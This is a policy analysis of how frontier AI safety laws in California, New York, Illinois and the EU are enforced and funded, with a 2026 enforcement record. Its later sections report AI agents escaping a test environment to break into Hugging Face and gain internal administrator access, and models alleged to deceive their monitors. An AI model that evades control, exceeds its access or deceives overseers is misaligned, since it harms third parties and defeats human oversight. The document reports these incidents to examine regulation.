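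Postponement may also make enforcement more likely to fade later, because enforcement starts further from the events that produced the law. The EU's first high-risk duties will begin 40 months after the AI Act entered into force, instead of the planned 24. Colorado's replacement law will start more than two and a half years after Polis signed the first version. By then some of the legislators who cared about these laws will have left office, and the officials who begin enforcing them may never have worked on them. None of these laws has been in operation long enough to test whether delay has this effect.

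### Why the table can't give a rate

The table lists six successful open changes in about eighteen months, but it doesn't show that governments weaken technology laws openly more often than quietly. It includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and open changes are far easier to notice.

Open changes to technology laws are easier to find than quiet nonenforcement because they have a bill number or a court order, so they can make up most of the published cases whether or not they are most of the actual ones. Suppose governments openly weaken 10 technology laws over five years and quietly stop enforcing another 30. If reporters and law firms find 9 of the open changes and 3 of the quiet ones, a researcher working from published reports would conclude that 75% of the weakened laws (9 of 12) lost force in the open, when the true share is 25% (10 of 40). With 30 open changes and 10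 quiet ones, the same rates of discovery would give 27 open cases and 1 quiet one, or 96% open.

Three of the six successful changes were to the same Colorado law, so only four laws were changed. The table also leaves out every technology law that nobody tried to change, so it can't be used to calculate what share of technology laws are changed.

The president announced the TikTok suspension five times, but even here, part of it was not public at first. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other companies, assuring them that they had broken no law and that the Justice Department was giving up any claims against them. The letters were released in July 2025 in response to a public records request, months after she had sent the first of them.

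## What the frontier AI statutes provide for enforcement and funding

Opponents changed most of those laws before companies had to obey them. Companies have had to obey California's SB 53 since January 1, 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Once a law is in force, its terms affect how easily officials can neglect it. A legislature can give enforcement power to one office or several, fund enforcement through fees or the annual budget, and make a missing report easy or hard to notice.

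The table compares the three state laws with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the California text. The other state texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

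| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office for registration failures | Attorney general; a state agency for registration failures | European Commission |
| Private suits over violations | Not for the act's penalties | No | No | None created by the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
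| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
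| Registration | None | Every two years, with a public list | Every year, with a public list | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, with a public list |
| Official reports on incidents | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 | None required yearly |
| Source of money | State budget | Fees from large developers | Fees from large developers | EU budget |

New York, like Colorado, rewrote its law early. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 repealed the original article, replaced it with one modeled on California's law, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to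 $1 million and $3 million.

Illinois's law doesn't require large developers to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028, a year after it takes effect.

### One attorney general in each state

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the act's penalty for a missing safety framework or an unreported incident. If that office stops enforcing the act, cities in California and Illinois can't fill the gap with their own rules, because California overrides local laws on this subject adopted since the start of 2025 and Illinois reserves the subject to the state.

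California may have a partial way around this. Its Unfair Competition Law, the statute that prosecutors would have to use against deceptive bots, lets district attorneys and some city attorneys sue over business practices that break other laws. Private plaintiffs can use it too, but only if they lost money or property because of the violation, which hardly anyone could show for a missing safety framework.

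The attorney general also cannot seek penalties from every developer that has duties under these acts. Every developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. But the penalty sections in all three states apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer with $300 million in revenue could therefore ignore both duties without risking the act's penalty. If such developers never comply, it would be wrong to call this fading, because the legislature never provided a penalty for them.

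Getting information to the lawyers may be just as difficult. California developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot sue. The statute lets that office share reports with other agencies but doesn't require it to send them to the attorney general. In New York, the office that receives reports must at least consider sending them to the attorney general. Illinois has the best arrangement because developers must report directly to the attorney general.

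New York's financial services department has broad rulemaking power, including the ability to consider new reporting duties, but its enforcement power is narrower than the "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" Davis Wright Tremaine describes. After a hearing, the department's AI office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information in its registration, and it can collect unpaid fees. It depends on the attorney general to enforce anything else.

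The three states can partly back one another up. A developer that offers its models nationwide will usually be subject to all three laws, and it is likely to publish one framework for everybody. Suppose that in a given year each attorney general has a 40% chance of having let enforcement lapse, an invented figure, and that the three lapses are independent. The chance that all three have lapsed is:

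0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or about 6%

The true figure would probably be higher, because one shift in political mood could affect all three offices, and federal preemption would remove all three at once. California's 15-day deadline is the weakest of the three, so another state's inactivity would matter more for urgent reports than for published frameworks.

The EU also relies on a single enforcer, the Commission, for its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine developers began on August 2, 2026. But the act gives others formal ways to prompt it to act. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission an alert about a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

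The possible fines are also much larger. For a company with €20 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is €600 million, about 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation, ignoring the exchange rate. A fine that large could deter a company even if it were unlikely to be fined.

### What outsiders can see

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, along with developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The exemption is reasonable, because a report could describe an unfixed security flaw or contain instructions that would help an attacker. But it also means that journalists can't use records requests to find out whether anyone has read the files.

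An empty file wouldn't prove much either. The states share a definition of a critical safety incident that covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
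- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If spies copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft. An office may therefore go years without receiving a report even if every developer complies. Ziosi lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the tasks California still faces.

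The yearly public reports on incidents should make neglect easier to notice, because officials have to produce them whether or not anyone is pressing for enforcement. California requires three reports: the Office of Emergency Services must summarize incidents, the attorney general must summarize what employees have disclosed, and the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions. The first are due at the start of January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official schedule for the report on definitions, lists a due date for every year with no end date. It also has columns for the filing date and a link, so anyone can see whether the department has missed a year. Colorado's replacement AI law guarantees only two enforcement reports.

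However, the reports in all three states are required to give anonymized totals only for incidents that officials have "reviewed", so a backlog may never appear in them. Suppose developers send California 12 reports in a year and the Office of Emergency Services reviews three. The published report would need to cover only those three, and readers might conclude that the year had been quiet. The office would have broken the law, because it must review every report from a developer, but readers couldn't tell this from the published report. The office "may" review incidents reported by the public but doesn't have to.

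Reporting under California's law could also lapse if the state accepts a federal substitute. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule with equivalent reporting standards, which a developer can then follow instead, even if the rule doesn't require reports to California. The office must withdraw the designation if the standards stop being equivalent, but the test concerns only what the federal rule requires, so the designation could remain in place even if a federal agency stopped enforcing the rule. California's attorney general could still sue a developer that broke the federal rule, but the state might have no reports to work from. New York avoids much of this problem by requiring developers to send it copies of their federal reports when they file them.

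### Audits and employees

The Illinois audit requirement is the strongest safeguard against quiet neglect in the three state laws. Each year a large developer must hire an outside firm to check whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor, who gets access to the unredacted documents, must describe any material failure to comply and assess the developer's internal controls.

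Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state. This should prevent much of the uncertainty under New York City's hiring law, where researchers couldn't tell whether an employer without a published audit was breaking the law. Illinois will publish a list of registered developers, so anyone could find the missing audits in an afternoon by checking each developer's website.

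A developer that wrongly believes it is exempt, or pretends to be, won't be on the list. An audit can also be late or superficial, and the developer chooses the auditor. If an auditor reports a serious violation and the attorney general does nothing, the audit has no further legal effect, but the inaction would be public, which California and New York don't guarantee. California's legislators considered requiring similar audits starting in 2030 but dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to a committee analysis reproduced by California Compute (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

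Under SB 53, employees can also sue over retaliation without permission from the attorney general or any other official. The act forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Relief is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), though employees can still seek remedies under other laws.

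These suits concern how a company treated an employee. A judge's order to reinstate a safety researcher doesn't require the company to report an incident, and the judge can't make the attorney general investigate one. The suits help against neglect mainly because court filings are usually public, while California keeps the employee's original report to the state confidential. The public might first learn from a lawsuit that an official had the information and ignored it.

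The protection is also limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of these incidents, so an engineer without those duties who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois protects a similar group and has added its AI act to its general whistleblower statute, which gives all employees a way to sue. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must use the state's general labor law.

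### Who pays for the work

SB 53 charges developers no fee, so the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services have to cover their work under the act from budgets that the legislature sets each year. The section that establishes a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, becomes operative only if the legislature provides money for it. The safety duties have no such condition, but in practice enforcing them depends on funding just as much.

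New York and Illinois charge large developers the cost of administering their laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the New York payments will fund the regulatory office. Each developer pays a "pro rata" share, but neither statute specifies whether shares are equal or based on something like revenue.

In a hypothetical program that costs $2 million a year, split equally among eight developers, each pays $250,000. If the state halves the program, each saves $125,000, or 0.025% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. That is too little to justify a lobbying campaign, and taxpayers save nothing, so a legislature looking for budget cuts gains little by cutting this office. Fees therefore protect the office against the kind of gradual cuts that reduced tax enforcement.

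Fee funding is only partial protection. State agencies usually still need legislative permission to spend the fees they collect. In Illinois, the agency estimates its own costs, so it can charge very little if it plans to do very little. The fees are also for administering the law and probably won't pay for the attorney general's lawyers, so a state could have a well-funded office that reads every report but a legal staff with no time to sue.

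Illinois puts penalties into a fund that supports its attorney general's work, which gives the office some financial incentive to enforce the law. But that money arrives only after a successful case, so it can't pay for the first one. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so a hard case against a company with excellent lawyers might cost more than it brings in.

The EU act doesn't charge developers for supervision either. The EU's general budget funds the AI Office, whereas very large online platforms and search engines pay a yearly fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. The Commission has a large permanent staff, but the AI Office must compete with the Commission's other work for people and money.

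### The 10^26 threshold

The threshold of 10^26 training operations is the part of the three state laws most vulnerable to policy drift. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier.

The states count both the initial training, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. They also count later fine-tuning and "other material modifications". The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification on social media that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. The models below the threshold therefore appear to be below it under the statutes' method of counting.

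Anthropic probably remains covered. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts to train a single model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same forum post, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed it. If he is right, Anthropic must still publish a framework, but only for its frontier models. These laws don't require transparency reports or incident reports for models below the threshold, though California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving them.

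California's whistleblower protections are broader and cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, even one trained with far less computing power. An employee at Anthropic could therefore be legally protected for reporting a danger that the company had no duty to report.

Better methods would push more models below the line. Nesov suggested that recent improvements might let a developer get about three times as much from the same computation. A model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would then need:

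3 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26

The laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they would no longer cover an equally capable model if more efficient training brought it below that threshold. His numbers are guesses. The laws will cover more models than before if developers use the saved computing power to train larger models, or if new companies start training at this scale.

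It is also unclear whether this is drift. Before Anthropic published its statement, Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the company's Opus 4 models, and afterward he concluded that some of them were probably below 10^26. If outside estimates were too high, the law may have had a gap from the start, because California's legislators chose a threshold in 2025 that many leading models had never reached. To show drift, a researcher would need comparable figures for the models of 2025, which developers don't have to publish.

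Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, may also let a company sell a model without a transparency report. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it only internally, and sells a smaller one trained on its answers with 5 × 10^25 operations. The large model is a frontier model, so the company must assess the risks of using it and would need a transparency report to sell it. The smaller one is arguably not a frontier model, because the state definitions don't mention the computation that produced its training material.

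EU law would cover both models. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and its explanatory text counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data toward that total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it, and can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it isn't dangerous enough to qualify.

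No state official has comparable power. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The final version leaves changes to the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. New York and Illinois ask the offices that run their laws to recommend updates in yearly reports. New York's office can write rules to implement the state's act, but a court would probably not let it replace a number the legislature put in the statute.

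Yearly advice makes it harder for legislators to claim they didn't know the threshold was out of date, but it doesn't make them act. Hacker's account of drift is largely about people who block updates. California's government is at least paying attention for now. In November 2026 the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

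Any replacement for the threshold would have its own problems. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, as a basis for limits that developers might adopt. But a law based on this measure would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, a later stage. The agencies in New York and Illinois that decide what goes into developers' registration statements could at least get better information now by requiring computing figures.

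### Can a court make officials enforce a law?

If an attorney general stopped enforcing one of these acts, its supporters might ask a court to intervene, but American courts rarely order officials to bring cases. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of the drugs because it had not approved them for executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court sided with it. The justices reasoned that an agency has to weigh its resources, chances of winning and other priorities, and that judges are poorly placed to do this.

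The decision left some room for challenges, since Congress can limit an agency's discretion by giving it guidelines to follow. The Court also declined to decide what would happen if an agency "consciously and expressly" adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. That possible exception is of little use against quiet nonenforcement, because an official who lets reports accumulate has expressed no policy.

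In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups argued that the federal Bureau of Land Management was failing to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. The law required the bureau to keep the land suitable for preservation but let it decide how. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a court can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. Judges can order an agency to issue an overdue decision, for example, but they can't take over the general management of the land.

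Both cases interpret federal law, so they don't control suits against state officials. But state courts use a similar distinction in deciding whether to grant mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a legal duty. The duty generally has to be clear and mandatory. In 2018 New York's highest court rejected a request to make New York City's police and other officials enforce animal cruelty and health laws against the ritual slaughter of chickens on public streets. It held that enforcing those laws involved discretion, which mandamus cannot control.

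A court could probably enforce several duties in the frontier AI laws this way. California's Office of Emergency Services "shall" set up a system for reporting incidents, review developers' reports and produce a yearly summary. New York and Illinois must publish their lists of registered developers. If California failed to produce a summary, an advocacy group would have a good case, because the failure would be obvious and California courts often let members of the public sue over public duties. Proving that officials had stopped reviewing incident reports would be much harder, since the reports are confidential.

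None of the three states requires its attorney general to sue anyone. A court could order California to publish an overdue report, but the state could comply with two pages of totals and still bring no cases. In the EU, outsiders can complain to the Commission, but if it does not act, EU courts will generally hear their challenge only if the missing decision would have been addressed to them or concerned them directly.

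### Why disuse rarely voids a law

Courts are also reluctant to treat long neglect as repeal. In the early 1870s, the local legislature of Washington, D.C., banned restaurants from refusing to serve people because of their race. Officials then ignored the ban for about 75 years, until campaigners rediscovered it and the city prosecuted a restaurant. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the government's failure to enforce a law neither changes nor repeals it. The reasoning is that letting officials repeal a statute by inaction would give them a power that belongs only to the legislature.

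Connecticut's ban on contraceptives shows how quickly a state can enforce a law it seemed to have abandoned. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the ban, largely because the state had almost never prosecuted anyone under it. Estelle Griswold and a doctor opened a birth control clinic in New Haven that November, and police arrested them within days. The Court struck down the ban in 1965 for violating the right to privacy, not for disuse.

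West Virginia's doctrine of desuetude is an exception, and a frontier developer would struggle to use a similar argument elsewhere. The developer's violations would probably be hidden, so it couldn't show that everyone had broken the law openly for years. It would also have lawyers who knew the statute was still in force, which would weaken any claim that enforcement was an unfair surprise.

If a new attorney general revived enforcement of SB 53, many older violations might still go unpunished, because California generally gives the state only one year to sue for a statutory penalty. A framework that was still missing, however, could count as a current violation. Evidence would remain available for longer, since SB 53 requires developers who redact sensitive material from their published documents to keep the full versions for five years. Illinois requires developers to keep each complete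 audit report for as long as the model is in use and five years afterward.

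## The first year of enforcing frontier AI laws

SB 53 was the only American frontier AI law that companies had to obey in 2026, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models before August. Most of the first year's record therefore comes from California and its attorney general, Rob Bonta.

### Hiring specialists in California

Before SB 53 took effect, Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, as Cease, Weaver and colleagues reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025). By February 2026 he was building an AI accountability program in his office, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

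Bonta was doing this by choice. A state Senate bill, SB 69, would have required the attorney general to set up a dedicated AI team and report publicly to the legislature on its work every year, but a committee held the bill in August 2025 (CalMatters, 2025). Bonta could build the program without the bill, but a later attorney general could just as easily shrink it, and there would be no yearly report under SB 69 to show the change.

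An announcement is also poor evidence of how many people have started work. New York City's consumer department had a record number of authorized jobs in 2026 while its staff shrank.

Some of the office's early AI work fell outside SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks. In January Bonta sent a cease-and-desist letter to xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of adults and possibly of minors. A technical specialist can help with both SB 53 cases and cases like this one, but an attorney general has an obvious reason to put those with identifiable victims first.

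### The Midas Project's allegations

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The law lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said in February that its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

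OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, said he did not find the wording ambiguous.

A weakness in OpenAI's defense is that the duty to follow a framework means very little if a company can reinterpret the framework on the day it releases a model. But this would have been a hard first case for the state. Bonta's lawyers would have had to prove what an unclear sentence meant and then, perhaps, how independently the model could work. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure that and relied on substitute tests.

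The Midas Project's second set of allegations, in September, was much easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it said it would assess every new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

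OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, the one at issue in February, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI's response doesn't fully answer the complaint.

SB 53 also requires a large developer's report on a new model to summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework. OpenAI might argue that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them, but if it assigned them and kept them private, it may have broken this requirement instead.

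The potential penalty depends on how a court would count. If each release were one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If each missing tier were a separate violation, it would be:

3 releases × 4 tiers × $1,000,000 = $12 million

Either sum is small for OpenAI, so a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more.

These complaints worked much as McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarms" should. An outside group read public documents, found an apparent violation and got the national press to report it. In February the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December California had announced no penalty under SB 53 over either set of allegations. Outsiders can't tell whether the office is building a case or has set the complaints aside.

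### A breach outside the reporting duty

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI itself disclosed the breach. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The statute's definition of a critical safety incident explains most of this. All but one of its categories require deaths, injuries or enormous damage, and a break-in that exposes another company's data can be alarming without causing any of these.

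The exception is the category for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which fits most closely. To apply it, the state would have needed to find that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Bonta later accused OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which sounds close to that category. The state's reading of the law was defensible, but it could have chosen a more aggressive one.

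State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have enacted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm, even if nobody was hurt. The breach would have been more likely to meet that test, though lawyers could have disputed whether it "demonstrably" raised the risk.

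On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It was the first major AI company to request changes to the law (Constantin, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

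This would close the most obvious gap, because nobody would have to be hurt before an incident counted. But the definition covers only attacks on third parties. Bonta has since alleged that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, which would not count. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls, but requiring those protections would not by itself require developers to tell the state when the protections fail.

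The legislature's session ended ten days later, which also limited what the request could achieve. Even so, the request goes against the expectation that regulated companies will try to weaken a law once it is in force. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, and a company that has already revealed an incident loses little if the state makes competitors reveal theirs.

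### Suing OpenAI without SB 53's penalties

Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which is fast for a complicated case against a large company.

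In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and misled the public about its precautions. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

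The complaint's caption lists two legal grounds, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. It doesn't list SB 53, and Bonta doesn't invoke it in his introductory summary of the case, so the state is probably not seeking the penalty that SB 53 provides.

SB 53 may still help to prove that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful. Because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws, Bonta could rely on SB 53 without naming it in the caption. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies include its published safety framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53. The caption and introduction show at most that SB 53 was not the main basis for California's most important AI case of the year.

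The older laws have practical advantages. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a fine, whereas a judge in a nuisance case can order a company to stop endangering the public. At $2,500 per violation, a company would have to commit 400 unfair-competition violations to owe as much as one maximum fine under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, so the total could be large for OpenAI, which has many customers in the state.

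The nuisance claim is also riskier than a claim about a missing document, because Bonta has to persuade a court that developing an AI model can be a public nuisance. Such cases can take many years. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000, and the case settled for $305 million only in 2019.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the dispute shows why a broader reporting duty would be useful. If SB 53 had covered these incidents, OpenAI would have had to report each one within 15 days. In November, the attorney general was still arguing over the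 full list of incidents, even with national attention and at least nine of his office's lawyers on the case. An attorney general with less interest in the subject might not have pursued the full list.

States without a frontier AI law also acted against AI companies. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June under consumer-protection and nuisance law and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. By November at least eight states were suing over harm from the company's chatbot, according to Boone. After the breach, a group of Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence for possible lawsuits, Forkast reports. These attorneys general belong to the same party as the president, who wants to override state AI laws.

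### A bill on "speed limits"

In early December Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls its main provisions "speed limits". The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI labs can use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. It would apply to the five fastest-moving labs and require independent verification of their monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

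The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. This avoids one cause of policy drift in SB 53, whose computing threshold only the legislature can change. It also gives the office far more to do. Five labs filing monthly would produce 60 reports a year:

5 × 12 = 60

SB 53, by contrast, requires incident reports only after rare and serious events. If an office stopped reading the monthly reports, it would still receive them on schedule, and developers would still pay someone to verify them. Without its own money and staff, the bill could therefore make neglect of the incident reports more likely.

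If the legislature passes the bill in 2027, it will normally take effect in January 2028. By then the events that prompted it will be well over a year old. Newsom will also have left office, since his last term ends in January 2027.

### New York and the EU

New York's new AI office announced its first full-time employee on September 21, just over three months before the state can enforce the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul named Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, deputy director, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office planned to require developers to register from November. Fees from those developers are supposed to cover its costs, so the office has a financial as well as a legal reason to register them first.

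One full-time employee is a small staff for an office that will register companies, read incident reports within days and publish a yearly assessment. But only a handful of developers are large enough to fall under the law's heavier duties. A few capable people could know all those developers well, though losing one or two staff could cripple the office even if its budget stayed the same.

Attorney General Letitia James, who would have to bring any case over a missing framework or incident report, appeared beside Hochul at the announcement. A week earlier her office had publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. She can use it to learn of incidents that developers conceal, but only the state's general labor law protects employees who use the portal.

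The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was only four months old in early December, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. Fines under European technology law usually take much longer than four months. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Its AI Office can begin by asking a company for documents, and the public may see no sign of a case. The lack of an early fine would therefore not be evidence of neglect.

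EU regulators may still take up some of the year's American disputes. The four risks in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework match those in the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the AI Act. If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, the AI Office has as much reason to ask about them as Bonta does. Signatories to the code are also supposed to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if no one is hurt. It's less clear whether this covers an experimental model that a company has never released.

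### Enforcement while attention is high

The table sorts the year's main public steps by the law behind them.

| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | New frontier law? |
|---|---|---|
| California's letter to xAI, January | Laws outside SB 53 | No |
| Midas Project's complaints, February and September | SB 53 | Yes, but no announced penalty |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI, June | Consumer protection and public nuisance | No |
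| California's subpoena to OpenAI, September | General investigative powers | No |
| New York's registration of developers, planned for November | RAISE Act | Yes |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Not as a stated basis |

Officials took their most forceful actions under laws that existed long before modern AI. This is partly because New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their acts, and partly because the year's biggest incident fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. SB 53 may also have had effects that don't appear in a list of cases. OpenAI wrote a framework that the Midas Project could hold it to, and a developer may have sent California a confidential incident report. The first anonymized summary of such reports isn't due until January 2027.

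Enforcement capacity grew during the year, at least on paper, but at a time when the people responsible for it had strong reasons to care. Few Americans named technology as the country's main problem in Gallup's polls, yet governors held news conferences about AI, and executives of several leading AI companies called for an industrywide slowdown in September. California's legislature passed a slate of AI bills (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). An attorney general who sued OpenAI in November 2026 could expect headlines, but the same suit in a year without a dramatic incident would cost the office as much and bring its head much less credit.

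Events this year therefore cannot show what happens after attention falls. A fairer test would be a complaint like the Midas Project's second one, about a few missing entries in a technical document, filed when no newspaper would cover it. Researchers would then need to find out whether anyone in the attorney general's office had read it.

They would also have to count enforcement under older statutes, not just SB 53 penalties. New York City's hiring law never had a period of strong enforcement to decline from. California is now in such a period with AI companies, but it is mostly enforcing older statutes. If the specialists leave and the lawsuits stop by 2029, a count limited to SB 53 penalties could be zero in both years and miss the entire decline.
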